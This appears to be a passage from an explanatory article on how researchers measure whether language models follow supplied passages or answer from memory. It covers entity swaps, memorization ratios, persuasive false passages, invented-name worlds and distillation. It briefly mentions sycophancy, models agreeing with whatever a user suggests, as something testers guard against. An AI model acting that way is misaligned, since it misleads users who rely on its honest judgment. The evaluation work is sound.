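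Wu and colleagues used closed-book scores to discard every question that a model had answered correctly without the passage. They then tested the model on the remaining questions, using versions of the passages that Wikipedia editors had since rewritten. On BoolQ, one model's accuracy was 71.1 per cent on the passages most similar to its training data and 12.5 per cent on the least similar. Human readers' accuracy did not fall steadily as similarity decreased.

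A score of 12.5 per cent on true-or-false questions is far below chance, and discarding the questions the model answered correctly closed-book may be part of the reason. On the questions that remain, the model had either given the opposite answer or abstained, so its memory can lower its score but not raise it. The lowest figure may also come from only a few passages.

### Why the tester needs to know each belief

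A closed-book score describes a whole test, but the tester has to know what the model believes about each question to sort passages into those that agree with the model and those that contradict it. A belief here just means an answer that the model gives consistently and ranks above the alternatives.

Suppose a tester skips this step and gives two models the same 100 passages, each with a false answer. Model C has a belief about 40 of the subjects and Model D about 90. Both read every passage correctly, but both answer from memory on 30 per cent of the passages that clash with a belief. Model C loses 12 marks and scores 88, while Model D loses 27 and scores 73. Model C looks more context-faithful only because it had no belief to override on 60 of the passages, as when a model that never knew the currency of Germany reads that it is the Deutsche Mark.

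One model's beliefs are a poor guide to another's. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors*, Llama 2 7B's closed-book answers conflicted with the passage on 2,555 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, while the larger Mixtral 8x7B's conflicted on 1,185. A tester who reused Llama's list of conflicts for Mixtral would misclassify more than half the questions on it.

### How to establish a belief

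The first step is to ask each question closed-book, in a fresh conversation with any search tool turned off, so that the model cannot see the passage. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) also asked for the background behind each answer. It discarded replies of "Unknown", because these left no memory to contradict, but kept wrong answers. In one example, a model names Demis Hassabis as the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. He is its chief executive, but the mistake still counts as the model's belief.

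A single reply may be right or wrong by chance, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *ParamMute* (2025) asked each question five times and kept it only if at least three answers agreed. This rule is reasonable for open questions with many possible answers, but it filters out nothing on true-or-false questions, because at least three of any five true-or-false answers must match. On a four-option question, a model guessing blindly would pass about 41 per cent of the time. If all five answers had to agree, blind guessing would pass 0.4 per cent of the time with four options and about 6 per cent with two.

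Repeating a question does not show whether the answer depends on the question's wording, so the tester should also use several paraphrases: "What is the currency of Germany?", "What do people in Berlin pay with?" and so on. The replies have to be compared by meaning. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) took 600 questions and sampled three more answers to each from GPT-3.5, at a setting that made its choice of words unusually random. Of the new answers, 25 per cent matched the original exactly and another 65 per cent were synonyms of it, which exact matching would have counted as different answers. The paper concludes that the vast majority of questions have a single answer in the model's memory, at least for this model.

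A model that answers a question consistently may still accept a different answer if one is suggested. To check this, the tester suggests each candidate answer in turn and asks the model whether it is correct. *Task Matters* (2025) kept a question only if the model accepted exactly one of the candidates.

Asking about a wrong answer as well as the right one guards against sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever a user suggests. A tester who asks only "Is the currency of Germany the euro?" and gets a yes has learned little if the model would also have said yes to the Deutsche Mark. A model that knows nothing about the subject and says yes to half of all suggestions at random will accept the euro and reject the Deutsche Mark one time in four. If the tester repeats the pair of questions in three wordings, it will do so every time only once in 64. The real chance of passing by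 luck is higher, because a model's replies to similar questions are not independent. Adding an absurd third suggestion, such as the peso, is an easy extra check.

For the Deutsche Mark passage, the results might come out like this:

| Closed-book answers | Euro suggested | Deutsche Mark suggested | What the tester concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro every time | accepts | rejects | believes it is the euro, so the passage contradicts memory |
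| Deutsche Mark every time | rejects | accepts | has an outdated belief, so the passage supports memory |
| Euro every time | accepts | accepts | may just be agreeing, so leave the question out |
| Changes with the wording | varies | varies | no settled belief, so leave the question out |
| "Unknown" every time | rejects | rejects | no belief found, so do not count it as a conflict |

The case in the second row is easy to miss. Because the passage is false, a tester who hasn't asked the model what it believes would assume the passage contradicts that belief, and would give the model full marks for following a text that matched what it already believed.

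Finally, the tester has to compare the model's belief with the passage, which is harder when the passage is a long document than when it is a single sentence. *ParamMute* used two other language models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, for this comparison and recorded a conflict only when both found one.

Strict checks also change which facts remain in the test. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) used only questions that every model in the experiment repeatedly answered correctly from memory. The models are easy to compare because they all answer the same questions. But facts that every model gets right every time are probably famous ones, and the rule excludes all wrong beliefs. A model might keep its answer about the euro but give up a half-remembered date at once, so results from such a list may not hold for weaker beliefs. Separate lists for each model will include weaker and mistaken beliefs,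 but two models' scores will then come from different questions.

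## Testing with passages that contradict the model

A tester who knows which answer a model gives from memory can write passages that contradict it. Writing them by hand is slow, so many researchers use entity substitution, in which they take a real passage and replace the name that answers the question with another name. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) automated the swap and used it to measure how often models answer from memory. Later researchers got very different results, mostly because they made the passages or trained the models differently.

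### Swapping the name

The software takes a question with its passage and answer, and keeps the question only if the answer is a person, a date, a number, an organization or a location. It then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage, and the replacement becomes the new correct answer. For example, one passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. The software replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", so a model asked whom the US fought in World War I should answer "Taiwan". The model still answered "Germany".

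Longpre and colleagues made four kinds of swap. The table shows each one applied to a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. The researchers read 80 to 100 passages of each kind, judged whether the replacement fitted the sentence, and marked the phrase that answered the question.

| Swap | Replacement | Example | Fluent (%) | Reader marked the expected answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
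| None | – | Saint Peter | 98 | 91 |
| Alias | another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | 86 | 80 |
| Corpus | an answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84 | 82 |
| Popularity | something of the same type, chosen by its Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98 | 87 |
| Type swap | an answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16 | not measured |

The main results come from corpus substitution. The human readers marked the expected answer nine percentage points less often after this swap than in the untouched passages, so part of a model's drop on edited passages may come from the editing itself. The alias swap tests for this because it replaces the answer with another name for the same entity, so the passage contradicts nothing. Even so, on questions the model had answered correctly before, at least 15 per cent of its replies after an alias swap matched neither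 name.

### The memorization ratio

The model was T5, a Google language model that Longpre and colleagues trained further on questions with passages. One version learned from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and another from NewsQA, a collection of questions about news stories. The researchers kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, swapped the name, and asked again. They sorted the replies into memory answers, text answers and others, and computed:

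memorization ratio = memory answers ÷ (memory answers + text answers)

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, cite one of these results as 17 per cent memory answers and 47 per cent text answers. Memory answers therefore make up 17 of every 64 answers of either kind, or about 27 per cent. *Three Regimes* reports the share of memory answers in Longpre and colleagues' work as 47 per cent, which looks like the figure for text answers, mislabelled.

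Across the datasets, the version trained on Natural Questions gave memory answers up to 20 per cent of the time and seldom gave the text answer more than half the time. The version trained on NewsQA gave memory answers up to 75 per cent of the time. In a separate comparison, the ratio was 29.5 per cent on questions from the model's own training set and 1.5 per cent on new questions whose answers had not appeared in that set. The model had probably never learned most of those answers, so the low figure is not evidence that it follows the context more faithfully. A correct answer given with the original passage does not show that the model already believed it, since the model may have read it in the passage.

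The ratio also ignores every reply that is neither the memory answer nor the text answer, which in Chen and colleagues' example is 36 replies in every hundred. Longpre and colleagues sorted 40 such replies by hand:

| Reply | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Made up | 19 | "the oiled bird" as the meaning of *El Pollo Loco* |
| Unrelated phrase from the passage | 7 | a count of farm workers, when the question was about farmers |
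| Text answer in another form | 5 | "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam" |
| Another correct answer in the passage | 5 | a second university that the person had attended |
| Memory answer in another form | 3 | "the astros" for "the Houston Astros" |
| Anything else | 1 | – |

Ten of the 40 replies were reasonable readings of the passage that exact-match scoring had marked wrong. Most of the rest look like real errors, though the "oiled bird" reply came from a passage in which *El Pollo Loco* means "Chile", which may have made the model less likely to follow the text.

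### Whether the passage was understood

After a swap, the passage no longer contains the original answer, so a model that gives it has almost certainly drawn on memory. The memorization ratio is good evidence of this, but it does not show whether the model understood the sentence about Taiwan before it answered "Germany".

Suppose that 100 replies include 17 memory answers, 47 text answers and 36 others. If none of the text answers was luck, r, the share of passages read correctly, is at least 0.47. If the model also understood the passages behind its memory answers, r is at least 0.64. Counting some of the 36 other replies as correct readings would raise r further. The counts are consistent with any of these values.

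Other results from Longpre and colleagues suggest that the model did process the new name. When they replaced a date or a number with a name, the model gave its memory answer at least 83 per cent of the time on questions like those it had trained on. It gave the text answer more often when the original answer was a person, place or organization. The kind of replacement would not have affected a model that ignored the passage. But the model need not have understood the whole sentence to behave this way. If a question asks for a date and the passage no longer contains one, the model might fall back on memory.

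The model's confidence is weaker evidence. When the model kept its memorized answer to a question from its training set, it was more confident with the original passage than with the edited one 63 per cent of the time. If the edits had no effect, this figure would be about 50 per cent. So the edits did affect the model, but they could have lowered its confidence simply by garbling the text.

Another of their experiments casts some doubt on the view that conflicts leave reading intact. They ran the test on a model that can only copy a phrase from the passage, like the early SQuAD systems, using questions it had answered correctly before the swap. It gave almost no memory answers, since the old name was no longer there to copy, but at least 15 per cent of its replies were neither the old answer nor the new one. Of 40 such replies, 26 were unrelated phrases from the passage and 10 were the new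 answer in another form. Either the editing damaged the passages or the clash disrupted the reading, and entity substitution cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Training with better passages

Chen and colleagues suspected that the model relied so heavily on memory because it was given only one passage. Systems that answer questions from Wikipedia usually fetch many passages, because any one of them may lack the answer. So the team repeated the experiment with Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5 that can read up to 100 passages at once, and swapped the name in all of them. The table shows their results on Natural Questions when the model was given the same number of passages in training and testing. The "neither" column is the remainder up to 100 per cent.

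| Passages per question | Passages contain the answer (%) | Memory answer (%) | Text answer (%) | Neither (%) | Memorization ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 44.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 88.7 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |

The ratio depends on the quality of the passages used in training. A model trained with 100 passages per question had a ratio of 1.5 per cent when it was given one passage in the test, compared with 14.1 per cent for a model trained with one. If the passage lacks the answer half the time in training, a model learns to answer without it. On TriviaQA, the ratio fell from 34.8 per cent with one passage to 8.5 per cent with 100.

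Longpre and colleagues had also found that worse passages in training led to higher ratios. When they added name-swapped passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. How often a model answers from memory therefore depends partly on what its training rewarded, and the two papers disagree less than they seem to from their headline numbers.

Chen and colleagues conclude that memorization is rare when retrieval is good. They are right that answers from memory are rare, but a third to a half of the replies in the lower rows gave neither the remembered answer nor the one in the passage, on questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap. A tester who reported only the ratio would miss this larger problem. A low ratio also does not prove that a model reads well. When Chen and colleagues edited passages so that they no longer supported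 any answer, for example by changing "won" to "did not win", the models still returned the old phrase with high confidence.

### Passages that sound convincing

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie and colleagues argued that models fail to follow swapped passages because the swap often makes a passage contradict itself. In one of their passages, London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

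The researchers had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. One claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites the French government's website and a royal palace in the town. A second program checked that each passage supported its answer. Eight models then chose between the answer they had given from memory, the passage's answer and "Uncertain". ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 had tended to keep their memory answers when the false passages were made by swapping the answer in an existing text. With two generated passages supporting the false answer, the memorization ratio (the share of memory answers, leaving out "Uncertain") was 3.7 per cent for ChatGPT and 8.9 per cent for GPT-4 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

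The researchers also read 50 cases in which a model kept its memory answer when a generated passage contradicted it. They traced 34 of these to an ambiguous passage, a common-sense question or a leading question, so resistance to contrary evidence does not explain all of the few remaining memory answers.

Memory had much more influence when the prompt also contained a passage that agreed with it. With one passage on each side, the ratio rose to 43.0 per cent for ChatGPT and 65.4 per cent for GPT-4. With two false passages against one that agreed with memory, GPT-4's ratio was still 50.3 per cent. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and Chen and colleagues found a similar preference when their passages disagreed.

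The length of the false passage also mattered. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full passage for each answer, it chose the false one 56.7 per cent of the time. When they cut the false passage down to the bare answer, that fell to 18.8 per cent. Cutting down the passage that supported the model's remembered answer in the same way made almost no difference. Models may therefore answer from memory more often when a passage is very short, like the sentence about the Deutsche Mark that Basmov and colleagues used, although the prompts in that study contained no rival passage.

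The generated passages are more coherent than the swapped ones, and they are also written to persuade. The Néma passage, for example, supports its claim with several invented details. The models also had only three options, so they could pick the one the passage supported by matching the name, without following the argument. High agreement with these passages shows that models will accept a convincing false text, which is worrying for anyone who uses them to search the web, but it does not measure how well they read.

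### Real documents

Researchers usually contradict a model's correct belief with a false passage. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov and colleagues instead found questions that a model got wrong closed-book and gave it a real document containing the right answer. In one example, the model answers that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the document reports that it was cholera.

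On six datasets, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept their old answer on 0.1 to 6.2 per cent of these questions. Averaged over the datasets, each model switched to the right answer about 77 per cent of the time, with memorization ratios of 2 to 3 per cent. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models seldom ignore a trusted document.

However, the experiment changed two things at once by using real documents and testing beliefs that were wrong. A model may have low confidence in a wrong belief, perhaps because it was guessing, which makes the belief easier to override. Some of the documents were also probably in the models' training data, so a correct answer about Tesla's cholera, for example, could come partly from memory. Real documents are useful for testing whether a search product will correct a model's mistakes, but they give the tester less control over what the model already knows.

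About 21 per cent of the answers matched neither the document nor the model's old answer, roughly ten times the share that repeated the old answer. When a model gives neither answer, ordinary misreading is a more likely explanation than a shift to memory.

Memory still had some effect. In one document, Coldplay headlines the Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé as a guest. The model had answered "Beyoncé" without the document, and it gave the same answer with it. Depending on the dataset, the old answer appeared in the document in 32 to 88 per cent of the cases where Llama kept that answer, compared with 5 to 28 per cent of all conflicts. Across the datasets, Llama was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its old answer when the document mentioned it. Kortukov and colleagues call this "parametric bias".

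The pattern may not come from the model's prior beliefs. Beyoncé is a natural wrong answer with or without the document, because she is famous and performed at the show, so a careless reader with no prior belief might also pick her. Kortukov and colleagues therefore changed the documents in two ways.

Kortukov and colleagues first blanked out the start of the old answer wherever it appeared. The models kept their old answers slightly less often, by at most 1.8 percentage points, but their accuracy did not improve, and on most datasets it fell a little. When the change made a model drop its old answer, the new one was usually also wrong. Kortukov and colleagues suspect that limited reading ability caused some of the original failures.

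Next, the researchers left the document unchanged and added a line after it containing the words "Unrelated text" and the old answer. On SQuAD, the share of questions on which Llama kept its old answer rose from 0.4 to 12.0 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 90.3 to 77.3 per cent. Difficult text cannot explain the drop, because the documents were the same and Llama had found the right answer in most of them without the extra line. This is some of the best evidence in this group of studies that a model can read a passage correctly and still give its old answer. The evidence would be stronger if Llama chose an added name less often when it had never believed that name to be the answer.

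### Openly absurd passages

Some testers, by contrast, use claims that nobody would believe. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2025) includes passages whose claims contradict common sense, like its subtitle's example that the moon is made of marshmallows. It has 4,992 question-passage pairs, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes it. Only some of these pairs use false claims. The rest test whether a model notices that a passage lacks the answer or that several documents disagree.

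On the part with false claims, a model gets credit for following the passage, even when the passage is absurd. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for made-up answers, reports that models often answered from common knowledge instead. Ming and colleagues found that even leading models often failed to keep to the supplied text, and that larger models did not necessarily follow it better.

A failure here reveals little about reading, since a model has to understand a claim to some extent to find it absurd.

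### Newer models

Luo, Rath and colleagues updated these comparisons in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026). They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on multiple-choice questions. The false passages came from Xie and colleagues' set, FaithEval and a new set on health, psychology and economics. The models had to give a short justification, then the letter of their answer. The prompt did not tell them to use only the passage, so a model could keep its own answer without violating its instructions.

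Most answers followed the false passage on every set except FaithEval. The share was highest on the new passages, especially those on psychology. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers more often than the other three models. So the same models can mostly follow the passages or mostly keep their own answers, depending on how believable the passages are, which accounts for much of the earlier dispute.

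Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the passage conflicted with the model's answer from memory. In every model, these responses were much more likely than the others to keep that answer. In Gemini and the two Chinese models, the conflict appeared more often in the reasoning written before the reply than in the justification a user would see.

When a model mentions that a passage conflicts with what it knows, it gives the tester evidence of understanding that an answer letter alone can't. One question describes a man with a stab wound who needs fluid drained from around his heart, but the false document recommends draining the chest cavity. A model that picks the heart and adds that the document wrongly recommends the chest has read the document correctly, even though a reading test would give it 0. If a model doesn't mention the conflict, the tester can't tell whether it noticed.

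Luo and colleagues then gave the models tasks that used the false documents, such as updating an emergency department's trauma protocol. The five models flagged the conflict in nearly all of the documents they had rated least plausible and in about a quarter of those they had rated most plausible. They also occasionally flagged a conflict in accurate documents, so a flag does not prove that a document is false.

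### Better answers, weaker use of the evidence

The other study from November 2026, *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* by Xu, Zhao and colleagues, shows how an ordinary improvement in a model can hide a growing reliance on memory. It examines distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In this version, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher's preferences at each word guide the training. The student was Qwen3-4B, the teacher was a larger Qwen3 model, and the questions came from QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers on language processing.

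Xu and colleagues made contradicting documents by changing one fact that determined the answer, such as a number, a method or the direction of a result, and then updating the sentences that depended on it. This is more careful than simply swapping a name. Automatic checks and human reviewers confirmed that the edited paper supported the new answer and no longer supported the old one.

Their main measure, evidence bypass, is the share of questions answered correctly with the original paper on which the model gives the same answer after the paper has changed. Unlike the memorization ratio, it keeps every reply in the denominator. In Chen and colleagues' example of 17 memory answers, 47 text answers and 36 others, the bypass rate would be 17 per cent and the memorization ratio 27 per cent.

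| | Before distillation (%) | After distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original paper | 49.0 | 52.4 |
| Accuracy with the changed paper | 44.5 | 39.2 |
| Evidence bypass | 20.1 | 35.8 |

Distillation raised the student's accuracy on the original papers by 3.4 points, but results on the changed papers suggest that some of this gain came from memory rather than better reading. Before distillation, the student's accuracy was 4.5 points lower on the changed papers than on the originals, and afterwards it was 13.2 points lower. On a second dataset, PeerQA, accuracy also rose on the original papers, by 2.1 points, and fell on the changed ones, by 2.6.

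Distillation raised the bypass rate most on questions where the student had already strongly favoured the original answer. Xu and colleagues measured this preference closed-book and divided the questions into four groups by its strength. The bypass rate rose from 12 to 17 per cent where the preference had been weakest and from 29 to 49 per cent where it had been strongest. This pattern would be expected if distillation makes a model more likely to answer from memory, but it does not settle whether the student still understood the changed papers.

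Xu and colleagues give a simple argument for why training can have this effect. If each question comes with only one document, a model that has learned to answer from the question alone can do as well as one that reads the document, so training does not favor reading. If each question is instead asked twice, with documents that support different answers, a model that ignores the documents gives the same answer both times and gets at most one right.

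They turned this into a training method that presents both documents and penalizes the student unless, for each document, it ranks that document's answer above the other's. Accuracy on the changed papers recovered to 42.7 per cent, and the rate at which the student bypassed the evidence fell to 25.9 per cent, while accuracy on the original papers stayed at 51.9 per cent. The student trained this way still bypassed the evidence more often than it had before distillation.

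A tester can use the same pairing and count a question only when the model answers both versions correctly. A model that always answers from memory, or always gives the same guess, then scores zero. Like any score on contradicting passages, this one still understates how well a model reads if the model shifts to answering from memory.

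## Testing with invented names and facts

Basmov and colleagues avoid knowledge conflicts by writing passages about invented people and things. The idea is older than today's language models, as researchers began removing familiar names from reading tests in 2015.

### Names replaced by codes

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) used news articles from the CNN and Daily Mail websites to make about a million questions for training reading programs. Both sites summarize each article in a few bullet points. The team removed one name from a bullet point, and the program had to work out the missing name from the article.

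Programs could often guess the answer without reading the article. One Daily Mail question was "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X", and another asked whether saccharin could help beat X. A program that has only learned which words usually occur together would answer "cancer" to both.

To prevent this, the team used software to replace every mention of a person or thing in an article with one code. It also shuffled the codes each time it loaded an article, so a program could not learn anything about a particular code. In one article, Jeremy Clarkson became "ent212" and the BBC producer he had allegedly struck became "ent193". Someone who followed the news could name the producer, Oisin Tymon, without the article, but would have to read it to know that he was "ent193".

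Hermann and colleagues concluded that scores on these questions measure reading comprehension. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) disagreed in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. Their simple program compared the words around the gap with the words around each code in the article, and used a few other clues such as how often each code appeared. It scored 67.9 per cent on the CNN questions, against 63.8 for the best neural network in the 2015 paper, so preventing a program from using what it knows about the world had not made the questions demanding.

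The codes also damaged some questions. Chen, Bolton and Manning's neural network reached 73.6 per cent, which they thought was close to the highest possible score. Most of the questions it missed were faulty, because the software had linked the wrong expressions or the codes had removed information that even a human reader needed.

### Renaming the answer

In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a person, an organization or a place, and replaced that name wherever it occurred, which leaves the passage looking like ordinary text. The new names came from other answers in the same test, from public lists of real names, or from a generator of random letters, which produced names like "Uqlcs".

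The table shows exact-match scores for BERT, an early Google language model that the team had trained to pick answers out of passages.

| Dataset | Original name | Name from the same test | Name from public lists | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
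| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

In the first three datasets, people marked the answers in the passages. SearchQA and TriviaQA pair each question with web text that contains the answer, whether or not the text supports it. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model trained on such pairs learns facts and shortcuts about particular names instead of learning to read the passage. For example, it might learn that Jack Higgins is a likely answer when the question asks for an author.

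Comparing the columns helps separate two effects of renaming. Substituting another name from the same test keeps the model from using what it knew about the original person or place, but the new name is still of a kind it saw in training. On TriviaQA this lowered BERT's score by 14.4 points. Using random letters instead lowered it by another 33.6 points, and most of that further loss must come from the strangeness of the names. The score of SpanBERT, a variant trained to fill in whole missing phrases, fell by 10.8 points and then by another 16.4. A tester who used only random letters would have concluded that BERT could hardly read TriviaQA's passages.

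Yan and colleagues' renamed passages differ from Basmov and colleagues' invented ones because they can contradict what a model has learned. For example, if the question asks who wrote a real novel and only the author's name has been changed, the passage conflicts with what the model learned in training. This did little harm in 2021, because the models could only copy phrases from the passage, but a model that writes its answer freely could give the real author. To remove the conflict, a tester has to rename the subject of the question as well, which here is the novel.

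### Fifty questions in three versions

Basmov and colleagues took 50 questions from WebQuestions, a collection of simple factual questions, using only questions that ChatGPT answered correctly closed-book. ChatGPT's answer, written out as a sentence, became the supported passage. They changed the answer in that sentence to make the contradicting version, and changed the subject in both the sentence and the question to make the invented one, for example replacing Mary Wollstonecraft with the Zogloxians. They used ChatGPT to help rewrite the sentences, then checked and edited each one by hand.

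The tests covered two releases of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4, with two prompts each, and LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, with one prompt each. Every model had a perfect or nearly perfect F1 on the supported passages and a slightly lower but still nearly perfect F1 on the invented ones. On the contradicting passages, GPT-3.5 fell below 70 per cent with both prompts and GPT-4 did with one, while LLaMA 2 and Mixtral kept almost the same scores.

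The value s roughly estimates the share of correctly read questions that a model lost by shifting to memory. If a model scores a nearly perfect 0.98 on invented facts and 0.70 on contradicting facts, then s = 1 − 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.29. GPT-3.5 scored below 0.70 on contradicting facts, so it lost a larger share.

On these passages, 93 per cent of the errors were abstentions and 7 per cent were memory answers. Suppose a model gets 35 of the 50 questions right. Of its 15 errors, about 14 would be abstentions and one would be a memory answer such as "The Euro". Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio, which leaves out abstentions, would be 1 ÷ 36, or less than 3 per cent. A tester who relied on it would conclude that the model almost always followed the passage, although it had failed on 30 per cent of the questions.

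The marking rules also discouraged answers from memory. For the published scores, the researchers accepted only a phrase from the passage or a reply beginning with "None", and otherwise asked the model again, up to 15 times. "The Euro" does not occur in the sentence about the Deutsche Mark, so a model that gave this answer had to try again. The researchers also ran the models without this rule to see their spontaneous replies, and found the same trends.

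Fifty questions are enough to detect a fall from nearly 100 to below 70, but not a much smaller one. Each question is worth two points, so the small difference between the supported and invented scores could come from a single question. A perfect score is not conclusive either, because a model that reads 94 per cent of such sentences correctly would get all 50 right about one time in 22.

The researchers checked only ChatGPT's beliefs, so some passages may not have contradicted the other models' beliefs, which would make those models look more faithful to the context than they are.

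The passages are also so short that they barely separate good readers from bad ones, and the test cannot rank models when they all score close to 100. The experiment shows that invented names can remove the conflict without making simple sentences hard to read. To find differences between models, Basmov and colleagues turned the same invented sentences into negated and hypothetical statements.

### Two worlds with the same facts

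Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, compared real and invented names on a much larger scale, with pages like those of an encyclopedia. They built two sets of pages that state the same facts in the same sentences, except that one set uses real names and dates and the other uses invented ones. They did this in four steps:

1. They sampled 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts in forms such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver".
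2. A language model invented a new name for every named person, place and thing. It knew what type of thing it was renaming and the new names of anything related, so when Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The researchers also moved every date forward by 39 years, which kept the order of events and the time between them.
3. A language model wrote a page about each person, place or thing, using only the renamed facts.
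4. A language model put the real names and dates back to produce the matching real page.

The order of the last two steps keeps the model from adding facts from memory. A model that writes a page about Austria may mention Vienna even if Vienna is not in the supplied facts, but it has no memorized facts to add about an invented country.

To check whether the renaming hid each page's real subject, the researchers showed every renamed page to GPT-5-mini, told it that the page described something real, and asked what it was. They deleted every page whose subject it identified. Two of the researchers also compared 798 facts with the pages that were supposed to state them and found no contradictions. The final version of each world had 6,290 pages.

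They then wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that require combining facts from two to four pages. For example, one question asks who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and the answer is George Vancouver. In the renamed world, the same question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, and the answer is Altheon Metronis.

Gu and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the knowledge advantage gap:

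knowledge advantage gap = score with real names − score with invented names

The table shows F1 scores for two of the models they tested. In the last row, the model received all the pages it needed, mixed with enough irrelevant ones to make ten.

| What the model could use | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
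| Memory only (closed-book) | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Repeated searches while reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| All the pages it needed | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

The closed-book scores show that the renaming worked. The models answered about a fifth of the real questions from memory and almost none of the invented ones.

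A single search raised both scores but slightly widened the gap between them. This was partly because the search returned 56 per cent of the needed real pages in its top five results, but only 45 per cent of the invented ones. The search system uses a language model to index the pages, and Gu and colleagues suspect that such systems work less well on unfamiliar material. When the search missed a real page, the answering model could also supply the missing fact from memory, which was impossible in the invented world.

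When the models received the right pages, the gap disappeared or reversed. The reversal was largest for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which scored 66.4 with real names and 76.7 with invented ones. So the models could read about unfamiliar things at least as well as about familiar ones, and a tester who measured only the whole search system would have wrongly blamed the gap on their reading.

The reversal is a problem for the simple model of scores, in which agreement with memory can only help. In that model, r is the share of questions read correctly and m is the share of misread questions answered correctly from memory. For GPT-5-mini, using the invented score for r and the closed-book score for m, the simple model predicts a real score of 0.901 + 0.099 × 0.216, or about 0.92. The actual score was 0.88. Gu and colleagues attribute the reversal to models being distracted from the pages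 by what they already know.

One of their questions shows how this could happen. It refers to "the winner of Matteucci Medal", meaning the physicist Philipp Lenard, and part of it concerns his student days. The medal has had many other winners, including Albert Einstein, and a model that has memorized them may pick the wrong one. In the invented version, the passages are the only source for the winner's name. If such mix-ups are common, the invented score measures reading better than the real score, even when the passages are true.

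*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) changed the model instead of the test, removing clues about particular people, places and things from its training text. The resulting models still had the general knowledge that reading requires, such as what a university is. When given the passage, they did better than ordinary models on SQuAD and Natural Questions, which also fits the idea that a model can read about a subject without knowing it beforehand.

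The knowledge advantage gap is harder to close when the task leaves information out. In a second test, Gu and colleagues had models travel from one page to another by clicking links. Given only the links, GPT-5-mini reached its target in 50.8 per cent of the real cases and 19.8 per cent of the invented ones. Given the pages as well, it succeeded in 52.3 and 30.6 per cent. One model, navigating to the Brussels metropolitan area, used the fact that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. Such knowledge helps in finding a route but would be a confound in a reading test.

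### Choosing the names

Unfamiliar names can lower a score for reasons unrelated to the facts in the passage. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced names in SQuAD 2.0 with African names taken from Wikidata. BERT's overall exact-match score fell only slightly, from 80.8 to 79.3 per cent. But the model abstained more often, so its score fell from 79.4 to 71.5 on answerable questions and rose from 82.3 to 87.1 on unanswerable ones.

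Abstentions on contradicting passages are not enough to show that a model has shifted to memory, because strange names can also cause them. The models Basmov and colleagues tested must have rarely abstained on the invented sentences, since their scores were nearly perfect. With longer passages, a tester should also count the abstentions on answerable questions in the invented version.

Replacing names changed some of Siro and Ajayi's passages in other ways. In one original sentence, the Normans gave their name to Normandy, a region in France. In the altered version, the Aremu gave their name to Nairobi, a region in Nigeria. The names of the people and the region are no longer related, and the sentence contradicts the fact that Nairobi is in Kenya. SynthWorlds avoids both problems by inventing the names and deriving related names from one another.

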